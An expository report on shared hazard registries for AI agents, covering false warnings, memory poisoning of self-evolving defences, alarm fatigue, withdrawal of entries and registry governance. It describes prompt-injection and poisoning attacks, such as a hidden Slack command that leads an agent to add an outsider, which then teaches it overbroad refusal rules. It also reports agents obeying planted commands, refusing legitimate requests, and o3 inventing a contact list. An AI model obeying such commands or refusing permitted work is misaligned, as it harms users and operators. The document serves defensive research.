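If the broken-down lorry in the last example didn't exist, every car on the side road would be making a pointless detour, but nobody would crash. False warnings generally do harm by making agents refuse or avoid things that are safe, as when a vehicle brakes for a car that isn't there. Security tests often miss this harm because they count successful attacks. As Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Defense*, an agent that refuses every request is useless, yet its attack success rate is zero.

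### When to heed a warning

As in the payment example, a warning is worth heeding when $p$, the probability that the hazard is real, exceeds $C/H$, the precaution's cost divided by the loss. By Bayes' rule, $p$ depends on three rates:

$$p = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of things that are hazardous, $h$ is the chance that the registry warns about a real hazard, and $f$ is the chance that it warns about something safe.

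Suppose that agents use 10,000 software features, of which 1% are faulty. The registry has correct warnings for 90 of the 100 faulty features and false warnings for 1% of the 9,900 sound ones, or 99. The probability that a warning is true is then 90/189, or about 48%. If an attacker raises the share of sound features with false warnings to 10%, there are 990 false warnings, and the probability falls to 90/1,080, or about 8%.

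Suppose a fault would take the reader 100 minutes to deal with and avoiding the feature takes 10. Heeding a warning is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of being true. If 48% of the warnings are true, the reader should heed them. If only 8% are true, it should ignore them all, so the attacker has made the 90 true warnings useless without deleting or changing any of them.

An agent that uses every feature once saves 90 × 100 − 189 × 10 = 7,110 minutes by following the original warnings. After the poisoning, it loses 1,800 minutes by following the registry's warnings, so it does better to ignore the registry.

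As false reports become more common, the longest precautions stop being worthwhile first. A 40-minute precaution against the same loss is worthwhile only while the false-report rate is below about 1.4%, and a 10-minute one only while it is below about 8.2%. A one-minute check requires only a 1% chance that the feature is faulty, so it remains worthwhile for a single reader until warnings are no longer evidence of a fault.

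### How one attack taught a defence to refuse

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed that an attacker can cause excessive caution without writing a false entry. They studied Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a system built by Le and colleagues that keeps something like a private hazard registry. After each task, a language model checks the record of the agent's actions for harm. If it finds any, another model writes a rule that describes the danger, when the rule applies and how to respond. Before later tasks, the software adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

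Le and colleagues used SED to reduce the attack success rate from 49% to 0.42% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted commands while using tools. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did without SED.

In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, Noor and Jiang hid a command in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, running on a Nemotron model, obeyed, and the judge correctly marked the episode as harmful. SED should have learned to ignore requests for membership changes that come from outside content, but it could instead write a broader rule against membership changes in general.

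In each of ten repetitions, the agent then received five legitimate requests to add or invite people. It completed all 50 when its memory contained an ordinary attack but not the planted episode. With the planted episode added, it completed 18 and refused at least one request in every repetition. It still completed all the unrelated tasks, and none of 60 further attacks succeeded. An average over many kinds of task, like the one Le and colleagues reported, could easily hide the effect of a rule that blocks only one kind.

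The effect varied between batches. In a second batch of ten repetitions, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36% in the first. One planted episode was enough to create the rule, and adding more did not broaden it. After a period of ordinary use, the completion rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and continued to affect requests to add several people at once.

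The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden command. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did so in eight attempts each on Slack and on a banking task, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts on banking. The model gpt-oss-120b obeyed and then refused legitimate requests, though less consistently than Nemotron. A resistant model is therefore safe from this attack if it learns only from its own experience. In a shared registry, however, one member's weaker agent could obey the command, and every other agent might then read the resulting rule. Noor and Jiang did not test a shared store, but nothing in the mechanism would prevent the rule from spreading this way.

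They also tried to corrupt SED more directly, in five ways:

- They tried to get a hidden command copied into a rule, but the model that wrote the rule left it out.
- They flooded the memory to bury a useful rule, but the search still ranked that rule highly because it was relevant.
- They added related rules in the hope that the software would merge them into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened the protection.
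- They put forged logs and receipts in tool results to convince the judge that harm had occurred. This failed in all ten cases, because the judge relied on what the agent had actually done.
- They split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps, and the judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

These samples are small. An attack that fooled the judge a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. But the results suggest that SED's weak point is how it generalises from a real attack, and a filter for forged evidence would not help with that.

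SED can also learn rules against legitimate actions if its judge marks them as harmful. The judge sometimes did this with actions such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for an authorised user. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. They note that the released AgentDojo test of SED used the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to learn from, so it could not have revealed the judge's mistakes.

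Overgeneralising can also make agents less cautious. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that agents' notes from harmless sessions led them in later tasks to skip safety checks and take irreversible actions without asking the user.

### Two repairs

Noor and Jiang tested two ways of keeping the rules narrow. The first gives the model that writes the rule a harmless example to set beside the attack, so that it can see where the difference lies. The second tests how broad a rule is before storing it:

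1. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule might block, such as inviting an outsider or adding several people at once.
2. The software checks whether the rule forbids an action without considering who asked for it. A model also judges whether the rule would block any of the eight requests.
3. If the rule is too broad, the software sends it back for rewriting, at most twice.
4. The software stores the new version if it is narrow enough and still detects the original attack. If no version passes, it stores the narrowest one that detects the attack.

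The table shows how many legitimate tasks each model completed. For gpt-oss-120b, it covers only the two tasks the model could reliably complete before the poisoning.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Breadth test | 88% | 60% |

Attacks still failed in every condition. The differences between the two repairs are small enough to be due to chance, and which repair did better depends on the model, so neither is clearly better overall.

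A person has to supply the harmless example, and it covers only the case that person thought of. Nemotron managed to add several people at once in three of ten repetitions with this repair and eight of ten with the breadth test. The breadth test narrowed nine rules but left one too broad after two rewrites. Even with these repairs, agents sometimes refused a legitimate request when the rule contained the right exception, and better wording in the store cannot fully prevent this.

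A hazard registry could adapt the breadth test, for instance by checking whether an entry would stop agents from doing eight ordinary tasks with the same library. However, it is hard to know which tasks are safe. A request from the channel's own user is legitimate, but when a library has a new fault, nobody knows yet which systems it affects. Where possible, the registry should run the eight tasks to see which fail.

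Another option is to store no general rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that stored rules with agents that kept records of past attempts and used them to work out new guidance for each task. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, agents succeeded 49% of the time with stored rules, 53.5% with the raw records and 60% with new guidance. Kim and colleagues had found short lessons more useful than raw logs, but their agents' memories all came from other benchmarks, so the details in a log were less likely to apply to the task at hand. Neither experiment measured unnecessary refusals.

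### Pairing each danger with a safe case

Noor and Jiang took the idea of a harmless example from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Membrane is a guard that allows or blocks requests to a model or agent. Each record in its memory describes when to block a type of request and which similar requests to allow.

Choi and colleagues removed these paired conditions to test their effect. In the tests with agents, the attack success rate fell from 25.9% to 19.4%, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 6.3% to 20.5%. The version without safe cases would therefore look better if only successful attacks were counted.

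They also tested poisoning at a rate of 20% through the guard's normal learning process. Records that presented harmless requests as dangerous raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. In a separate test, records that presented dangerous requests as harmless raised attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The guard resisted the poisoning fairly well because its search seldom returned the poisoned records, and a second relevance check removed more than a third of those it did return.

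An attacker who could write directly to the memory did more damage, raising false refusals to 32.1%, while attack success in the matching test stayed at 2.1%. When Choi and colleagues gave unvetted records a tenth of the normal weight in searches, the poisoned records stopped appearing and false refusals returned to 10.8%. In an open registry, the same setting could also hide a newcomer's true warning.

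Even genuine learning made the guard more cautious. When Membrane learned from a stream of attacks of an unfamiliar kind, false refusals rose in 11 of 12 tests. In the most extreme case, they rose from 5.1% to 17.0% while attack success fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. That might be a good trade for a guard, but the operator needs to measure both rates to judge it.

### True experience that does not transfer

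An attacker can also make agents too cautious by giving them a correct solution to a rare problem. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that draw general rules from their past work. The attacker poses as an ordinary user and submits an unusual problem, a method that solves it, and a false warning that not using the method would lead to disaster. The agent confirms that the method works, then adopts a rule to use it on ordinary problems, where it fails.

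With GPT-4o, the attack reduced accuracy from 91% to 40% on school mathematics and from 87% to 43% on medical questions. On tool-use tasks, accuracy fell less, from 98% to 87%, but the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9. The effect was much weaker when the agent drew its rules mainly from ordinary cases, which would probably outnumber the attacker's in a busy registry.

The problem and solution alone achieved the attacker's aim in 15% of mathematics tests, and adding the invented disaster raised this to 59%. An automated auditor that looked for false or harmful content reduced the success of four other attacks to below 15%, but reduced this one only to 40%.

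Exaggerating a hazard's severity can easily make agents take unnecessary precautions, because they should take a precaution whenever the expected loss from skipping it exceeds the time it takes. Suppose an agent accurately reports that one old server needed a ten-minute database restart before an import. If skipping a necessary restart would waste 100 minutes, other agents should restart only if the chance that they need to is above 10%. If the entry falsely claims that skipping it would waste 10,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and nearly every reader will restart its database. A registry should therefore base severity on losses that agents have recorded, rather than let the writer set it. Wang, Lou and colleagues propose that agents also look for a wider range of test cases before turning an experience into a rule.

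### When a blocklist cuts off a legitimate service

Shared blocklists have made similar mistakes. Google's Safe Browsing is a list of dangerous sites that Chrome, Firefox and other browsers use to warn visitors. In October 2025 it listed the web domain of Immich, an open-source program for storing photos. A full-page warning made the team's sites effectively unavailable to most people (Rasmussen, 2025, *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*). The pages Google named were test copies of Immich's own software, but the warning covered the whole domain, including unrelated internal services.

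Google accepted the team's appeal within a day or two. When the developers created another test copy, Google listed the domain again. The appeal had removed the entry without changing whatever had produced it. (This is the team's account, and they could only guess at Google's reasons.)

Agreement between sources does not prevent false alarms. On 6 March 2026, a Palo Alto Networks security service classified an address behind Microsoft Office's content servers as phishing for nearly four hours. Palo Alto Networks' *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026) attributes the error to several outside intelligence feeds that had all marked the address as malicious.

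Attackers can also provoke false listings. In October 2024, someone sent internet traffic with forged sender addresses so that relays in Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, seemed to be probing other computers. Automated systems sent complaints to the companies hosting the relays. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account of the attack, concludes that the attacker probably wanted to get the relays onto blocklists. A few relays went offline temporarily, but Tor's users were unaffected.

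### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many alarms respond to them more slowly or ignore them. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, caused by problems such as a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds.

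An extra 100 alarms an hour were associated with response times about 0.8 seconds longer for severe alarms and 21 seconds longer for less severe ones. Some of this increase may be because staff have more to do in hours with many alarms. The study also could not separate false alarms from real ones.

Other hospital evidence is consistent with this. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites studies in which doctors overrode more than 90% of medication alerts. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, warnings stopped 54% of the prescriptions they flagged, while low-level reminders stopped 1%. The evidence on public weather warnings is mixed. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) cites one study in which local false-alarm rates predicted how people responded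 to tornado warnings, and another that found the fear of "crying wolf" may be exaggerated.

A language model doesn't get tired, and these studies don't show how it would react to repeated false alarms. People learn to ignore alarms partly because they remember earlier false ones. An agent that starts each session without such memories may keep heeding warnings even when 92% of them are false, and waste time on each false one. To apply the threshold rule, it needs the registry to include how often warnings of that kind turn out to be true.

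Agents may also raise alarms that aren't in the registry. Fadurudeen gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 access to official weather alerts and tested it on 32 cases where there were none. In 28 of them, the model still reported some danger, though nearly always a minor one. When Fadurudeen added a sentence telling it to state plainly that there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, this fell to ten cases. A longer set of instructions eliminated the problem. A registry search that finds nothing could return a similar sentence instead of an empty list.

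### Filtering out true warnings

Strict filtering can make a registry look clean while removing what agents need. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a defence that let no poisoned entries into an agent's memory, but only because it rejected all 23 candidate entries and left the memory empty.

The earlier example shows how a less extreme filter can have the same flaw. The poisoned registry had 90 true warnings and 990 false ones, and each reader could spend 10 minutes to avoid losing 100. The table compares two invented filters.

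| Filter | True warnings left | False warnings left | Chance that a warning is true | Saving if the reader heeds them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 990 | 8% | −1,800 minutes |
| Moderate | 72 | 99 | 42% | 5,490 minutes |
| Strict | 18 | 10 | 64% | 1,520 minutes |

The strict filter makes each remaining warning more reliable, but it leaves 82 of the 100 faults without a warning, so the reader loses most of the benefit. An operator who checked only the accuracy of stored entries would choose the wrong filter. To notice the missing warnings, the operator would also have to check a sample of rejected entries.

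In this example, losing a true warning wastes 90 minutes of the reader's time, and removing a false one saves 10. A stricter filter is worthwhile only if it removes more than nine false warnings for each true one it loses. If the precaution took one minute, the filter would have to remove more than 99, so a registry should filter entries that recommend quick precautions less strictly.

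## Correcting, expiring and withdrawing entries

No filter can catch an entry that becomes false later, as the warning about Stripe's status codes would if Stripe fixed them. An entry ends when it expires, its writer cancels it, or others overturn it. The table compares the rules for each case in road warnings, threat intelligence and Wilson's draft of cq.

| | Road warnings | Threat intelligence | cq draft |
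|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | After a set period, sometimes only seconds | At an end date, or as a score falls with age | Confidence falls after 90 days without confirmation |
| Cancellation by the writer | Cancellation message | The producer marks its record as revoked | Possible in an organisation's store, but not in the public one |
| Overturning by others | Negation message | Separate opinion record | Flags, or a newer entry that replaces the old one |

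ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) gives a lifetime of 20 seconds for a road warning that traffic has suddenly slowed and 60 seconds for one about a local slowdown. It lists any other lifetime, or a warning that has already expired, as a possible sign of a faulty or dishonest sender. Cars must be able to issue and update warnings, but ETSI makes cancellation and negation optional, so a receiver can count only on expiry to end a warning.

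MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence, can lower an indicator's score gradually:

$$\text{score} = B\left(1 - (t/\tau)^{1/\delta}\right)$$

$B$ is the starting score, $t$ is the time since the last sighting, $\tau$ is the age at which the score reaches zero, and $\delta$ controls how steeply the score falls at first. If $\tau$ is 120 days and $\delta$ is 2, the score falls to half of $B$ after 30 days. A new sighting resets $t$ to zero.

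A confirmation does the same in cq's draft, though Wilson doesn't specify how fast confidence falls after the 90 days. Lowering confidence in entries that go unconfirmed is risky for rare hazards and widely heeded warnings, since both produce few confirmations.

### Choosing a half-life

The right lifetime depends on how quickly hazards of that kind disappear. Suppose an entry is 90% likely to be true at first, and a real hazard is equally likely to end in any given minute or day. The probability that the hazard still exists after time $t$ is

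$$p(t) = 0.9 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the time it takes for the probability to halve. The table uses invented half-lives for a broken-down lorry and for a fault in an online payment service.

| Hazard | Half-life | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken-down lorry | 15 minutes | 57% | 6% | 0% |
| Payment service fault | 180 days | 90% | 90% | 64% |

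cq's rule would keep the lorry warning at full confidence for three months, while a 20-second rule would remove the payment service entry before most agents could read it.

How long an entry stays useful also depends on how long the precaution it advises takes. A one-minute check against a 100-minute loss is worthwhile until the probability falls to 1%, which takes $180 \times \log_2 90$, or about 1,170 days. Moving to another payment company takes 80 minutes, so it is worthwhile only until the probability falls to 80%, which takes 31 days. A single expiry date would be wrong for at least one of these precautions. If the registry stored the half-life instead, each reader could work out its own limit.

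Exponential decay suits entries about faults in an online service, because the owner could repair the service on any day. It doesn't suit an entry about a fault in version 3 of a library, because version 3 will always have that fault. A version number is more useful than an expiry date in that entry.

### Reporting a dishonest sender

Expiry doesn't stop a sender from issuing more false warnings. For example, a car on a motorway might warn that traffic has suddenly slowed while the car itself is travelling at 100 km/h. ETSI's specification, revised in January 2026, describes how cars can report such a sender to a central authority.

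1. **Detection.** A receiving car compares the warning with the sender's next routine message, which gives its position and speed. In ETSI's example, the warning is suspicious if the sender is moving faster than 30 km/h with its hazard lights off. Other checks look for impossible values, or for conflicts with the sender's earlier messages, a map, the receiver's sensors or other cars' messages.
2. **Report.** The receiving car attaches the original messages as evidence. It signs the report with one of its short-term certificates and encrypts it for the authority. It doesn't have to report everything it detects, and it should not send repeated reports about the same event.
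3. **Judgement.** The authority checks the evidence, combines it with other information and decides what happened. ETSI specifies what a report must contain, but not how much evidence justifies a penalty.
4. **Exclusion.** The authority can have the system revoke the sender's certificates. A revocation list tells other cars not to trust its messages, and a separate denylist tells certificate issuers not to give it new ones.

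This process is too slow to protect the car that receives the false warning. That car may have to wait for a connection, perhaps at a charging station, before uploading its report. Excluding the sender protects drivers who would have met it later.

### False accusations

Attackers can also use a reporting system against honest participants. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) describes slander attacks, in which someone files false reports, perhaps under Sybil identities, so that the authority revokes an honest car's certificates. 5GAA also asks whether a carmaker could manipulate the system by reporting only other makers' cars.

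The attached evidence is the main protection against false accusations. An accuser cannot forge another car's signature, so it cannot invent a message in which the victim claims an impossible speed. But if an attacker claims to be exactly where an honest car is, the two signed messages contradict each other, and neither shows which car is lying.

Holding reporters accountable would discourage slander, and the authority could check whether a reporter's equipment works, but 5GAA warns against making reporters give up much more privacy than drivers who report nothing. ETSI requires that the authority be unable to link a car's short-term certificates to its long-term identity. This requirement probably makes it harder to notice that five reports came from one car.

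A denylist could also exclude an honest car with a broken GPS receiver. 5GAA suggests removing the car from the list after a certified mechanic repairs it, but in 2022 the process for this was still an open problem. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) proposed matching the remedy to the severity of the misbehaviour, with software updates as one option, but found no standards for deciding which remedy to use.

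A hazard registry could also use milder remedies than a ban, such as stopping an agent from publishing about security while letting it report faults in payment services. After a ban, an agent's entries stay in the registry until someone reviews them, whereas a banned car's last warning about slow traffic expires within a minute or so.

### Whether agents stop using withdrawn information

Deleting a bad entry from the registry is not enough, because readers may have copied it into their own memories, built plans on it or written new entries from it. Few experiments have tested whether agents stop relying on withdrawn information, and those are recent. Their main tests each involve a single agent or model, so they provide little evidence about how a withdrawal would spread among thousands of readers.

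Marking a record as withdrawn may have no effect, even within one store. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked agents to make a decision. In one case, the old policy allowed the agent to send personal data to outside companies and the new one forbade it. Graphiti returned both policies, as did mem0 with its default filter turned off. Both systems always ranked the withdrawn policy first, and agents acted on it in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

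When the software kept withdrawn records out of the search results, agents never took the harmful action. Telling agents to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate of harmful actions only to 37.2%, because the text they received didn't show which policy was outdated. A registry should therefore exclude withdrawn entries from search results by default.

The systems were also poor at recognising a withdrawal in ordinary text. When Shen and colleagues described the change of policy in prose, three systems stored both versions and did not mark the old one as withdrawn in any of the nine cases. An early version of the researchers' own filter guessed which of two conflicting records was newer from the order of search results. On a store that supplied no dates or status, it hid the current policy and raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. Writers should therefore withdraw an entry by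 its identifier rather than by publishing a contradictory one.

Models can also abandon conclusions they should keep. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. After the models chose candidate B, who had priority, the researchers withdrew that priority. The models switched correctly 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but chose B only 46.7% of the time when B had the highest score and was still the right choice.

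Brief reasoning before the answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In a test of five of the models, instructions to review the remaining evidence added only 8.6 percentage points. The bias was not universal. On a task about tracking changes over time, models answering without reasoning did slightly better when the answer should stay the same. All ten models tested were fairly small, so the most capable models may do better.

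A withdrawal notice should list the evidence that remains. If one of three independent reports about Stripe proves false, the other two may still give readers good reason to check each reply for an error message. Park and colleagues did not test whether such a list would help.

Software can also remove everything an agent derived from a withdrawn record. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, tested this with agents that listed patients' medicines from intensive-care records. After the simulated hospital withdrew a misfiled pharmacy record, the software removed the notes based on it, rebuilt them, or had the agent reread the current records. The drug in that record appeared in none of 288 later lists. This was expected, because nothing the agent still saw from the record included the drug.

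Updating a value was less reliable. When a drug's strength changed, the two models adopted the new value for all 13 patients after rereading the records, but for only 8 or 9 after rebuilding or repairing their memory. The correct value was in the memory each time, but the models left it out of the list. This gap could be due to chance, since none of the main tests in a later confirmatory run found a statistically significant difference.

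On short records, repairing memory used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as reading the records again. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens in total than reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but reading only the relevant documents still used the fewest. Registry entries are short, so an agent could store just an entry's identifier and fetch the current version when needed, which would leave it no old copy to correct.

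### What a full withdrawal needs

Many agents will keep copies anyway, and some will publish new entries based on them. Suppose 1,000 agents read a false claim that Stripe loses payments. Five of them write new entries based on it, and each new entry reaches 400 other agents. A notice to the original readers would miss 2,000 of the 3,000 agents that saw the claim. A full withdrawal would therefore need these steps:

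1. The registry stops returning the entry in searches.
2. It follows links from the entry to any others that agents derived from it. It keeps those that an independent observation also supports and withdraws the rest. (MemoRepair, a system that Chu describes, similarly withdraws derived memories and then selects repaired versions to restore.)
3. It uses a log of retrievals to notify every agent that received any of the withdrawn entries. The notice gives the entry's identifier, the reason and the remaining evidence.
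4. Each reader's software removes its copies and finds the plans and decisions based on them. A person may have to decide whether to reverse a costly one, such as a move to another payment company.

The second step fails if an agent didn't record where it got a claim, though the retrieval log can help identify likely copies.

Wilson's design includes only some of these notices. If the public store flags or replaces an entry, it notifies the organisations that contributed to the entry, but not those that only read it. Each contributor then decides whether its own version still holds.

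A notice may also arrive after the agent's session has ended. The registry could instead publish a list of withdrawn identifiers for agents to check at the start of each session, much as cars check a revocation list. The registry wouldn't need a log of readers, which could reveal what each company is building, but it couldn't tell which agents had missed the withdrawal.

### Keeping a history while removing content

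Investigators need to know who wrote a false entry, who approved it and when the registry withdrew it. An append-only record preserves that history because nobody, including an attacker, can edit or delete what is already in it. But an entry might contain a customer's name, a password or a dangerous command that the registry has to remove. European data protection law also gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances.

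Wilson's draft makes it difficult to remove entries from the public store. Contributors grant an irrevocable licence, and one storage option is a decentralised network that would make entries immutable. Wilson relies mainly on automated filters to catch personal data before storage, but some will get through. Even the approval history in the draft's sample entry contains a reviewer's (invented) email address.

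*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that keeps every observation in an archive but controls which ones can influence an answer. This would suit an outdated warning, which investigators may need later, but not a leaked password, which would still be readable in the archive.

A registry could delete an entry's text without losing its history by storing the two separately. The permanent record would hold each entry's identifier, dates, decisions and a fingerprint (a short code that software computes from the text). The text and the names of writers and reviewers would be in an ordinary database that the operator can edit. After a deletion, the record would still show that the entry existed and why the operator removed it.

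A fingerprint can still reveal a short text such as a phone number, because someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched. The software should mix a random secret into each fingerprint and delete the secret together with the text. Readers' copies must be deleted too, so the withdrawal notice should identify the entry without repeating its text.

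## Who may read and write, and why they would

Only an operator that controls every reader of a registry can be sure that all of them have deleted a withdrawn entry. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of control over groups of agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they write together or take from a platform. In an open environment, agents deal with one another without a central authority. The report is about agents in general, but these levels also fit registries.

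| | One organisation | Known group | Open public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | It deployed every agent | Members accept an agreement | Whatever a reader can verify |
| Writer's identity | Each agent has a named owner | Members share an identity system | Nobody can require one system |
| Tracing a false entry | One log of all agents' actions | Each member signs its own part of a joint log | Only the records that writers choose to keep |
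| Response to a false entry | Stop the agent and undo its work | Suspend the agent or start a dispute | Refuse to deal with the writer |

Even a small, closed group can share a false belief. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared digital space. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each agent lost more than eight hours. A label showing that Sonnet had created the file, rather than found it, might have prevented this.

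Agreement among one organisation's agents is also weak evidence, because they often share a model. Even different models share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A group of organisations can provide more varied evidence, but its members may use the same words differently. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates for 3 July. Similarly, "high severity" could mean a lost hour at one company and lost customer data at another. A membership agreement can define such terms, require members to test the system together, and limit what they share. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns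 instead of customer data.

In the open tier, readers have to assume that some writers are hostile. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found 506 attempts to plant commands within 72 hours. A separate investigation found that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after a reader had checked it. A registry can prevent this by signing each approved version and sending every change back for review.

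The operator of a public registry has more control than this, since it can require accounts and delete entries. However, Reid and colleagues put even users with accounts in the open tier if nobody can rely on them to follow the rules. A registry that anyone may join is likely to have such users.

### cq's rules for the public store

Wilson's draft sets out two ways for an entry to reach cq's public store. A company's staff must approve an entry before nominating it. An individual can nominate an entry directly, after automated checks and a lighter review by the community. Human reviewers then apply the same standards to both, and nobody may review their own entry.

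The draft's reason for the lighter path is that individuals are less likely to handle a company's personal data or secrets. This supports relaxing the privacy checks but not the checks for false claims, since an attacker would probably pose as an individual.

Besides requiring confirmations from varied organisations, Wilson wants software to flag any writer that contributes an unusually large share of entries. Reviewers can also merge related nominations. If three companies each reported that a payment service sends the same notification more than once, a reviewer could combine their reports into one entry with instructions for agents to store each notification's identifier and skip repeats. The entry would start with three observations supporting it, unless the companies were all repeating the same forum post.

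Some related systems make writers put down a deposit, or stake, that they lose if an entry proves false. Wilson gives stakes less weight than independent confirmation and human review because a rich company could afford to keep losing them, a risk the draft calls "pay to pollute". Suppose the stake is $1,000 and reviewers catch 90% of false entries. Each attempt costs a dishonest vendor $900 on average. If a false entry that survives brings in $20,000 of business, each attempt earns $2,000 on average, for a net gain of $1,100. An independent developer earns nothing from an honest entry and, if reviewers wrongly reject 5% of honest entries, loses $50 on average. The stake would therefore discourage the developer but not the vendor.

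Wilson also suggests making it easy to confirm an entry and hard to introduce a new one. This would make the store more difficult to flood, but it would also discourage first reports of new hazards. Easy confirmation would also help an attacker with many Sybil identities.

### Whether human review can keep pace

Wilson leaves open whether human reviewers can handle millions of entries. If 100,000 agents each proposed one entry a week, there would be 5.2 million entries a year. At five minutes per entry, reviewing them would take about 433,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 255 people. If software could recognise 19 out of 20 entries as repeats, 13 people could review the rest.

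The volume could grow quickly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of tools that agents can connect to through a common standard. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

A small shortfall in review capacity causes long delays. If 1,200 entries arrive each day and reviewers can handle 1,000, then after 90 days there are 18,000 in the queue and a new entry waits 18 days. Reviewers may instead keep up by checking less carefully. Reid and colleagues describe how people who approve many automated requests start to trust them too much and eventually approve them by reflex. They recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many reviewers catch.

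To share the work, Wilson suggests a system like Stack Overflow's. New members could only propose entries, experienced ones could review for an organisation's store, and the most trusted could review for the public. Reviewers whose approved entries often attract flags would lose their privileges. This could supply many more reviewers, but it would identify a bad reviewer only after readers had acted on that person's mistakes.

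On Stack Overflow for Agents, each owner reviews their agent's drafts, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of agents. But the owner may have an interest in the claim. A vendor could approve its own agent's praise for its product. cq's ban on self-review is meant to prevent this.

Human review can probably keep up with new entries only if registries reserve it for those that could do the most harm. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar division for agents' actions, with automated rules for low-risk, reversible ones. After automated tests, a registry could publish an entry that recommends a one-minute check and label it as unreviewed, but an entry that advises readers to change payment companies should wait for human review.

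### Why a company would publish

Writing for a registry takes work that mostly benefits others, whereas reading one takes none. In the earlier example, an entry about a 50-minute hazard saved a group of 1,000 agents 760 minutes, before counting false warnings. If the company that wrote it runs ten of those agents, its share of the saving is about 8 minutes. If an employee spends 15 minutes preparing the entry, the company loses about 7 minutes overall, while everyone else gains 752. A company that runs all 1,000 agents would gain 745 minutes, so the incentive to write is strongest when one organisation runs all the agents.

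cq's levels reduce this problem because a company already has a reason to write entries for its own store. Publishing one then costs only the extra work of removing internal details and getting approval. A cq command also makes the agent look back over a session and draft possible entries, which the developer can approve or dismiss. Wilson points out that competitors already contribute to shared software such as Linux, but concedes that companies may be less willing to share what they learn from daily operations.

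A registry could instead require members to contribute before they may read. But agents can write entries with almost no effort, so this rule would probably attract filler.

Publishing can also expose the writer. An entry reporting that an agent deleted a customer's database warns other agents, but the company's customers and their lawyers can read it too. Reid and colleagues argue that concern for reputation keeps many failures out of public databases, especially the subtle ones that companies discover internally. Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems also lack legal protection. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer when several have the same flaw.

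Anonymous reporting would help, and the founders of AIUC, which develops a standard for AI agents, recommend it in a commentary for SC Media. However, readers can't check an anonymous writer's track record. A trusted operator could solve this by keeping the writer's identity private and publishing only a pseudonym with a trust score.

Wilson considers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an agent prove it had solved a kind of error without revealing the company or service involved. Hiding the company would be useful, but hiding the service would make most warnings useless, because an agent needs to know which service, such as Stripe, has the problem.

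### When attackers can read the registry

Some warnings help attackers as much as defenders. The entry about Stripe's status codes gives an attacker little to use, but an entry about how to bypass a service's login could lead to break-ins before the owner fixes the flaw. The registry should first send such a report privately to the owner. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would pass reports of AI flaws to every affected developer.

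Restricting readers to a known group offers limited secrecy. If each of 100 members has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Registry operators should therefore assume that a warning shared with a large group will soon become public.

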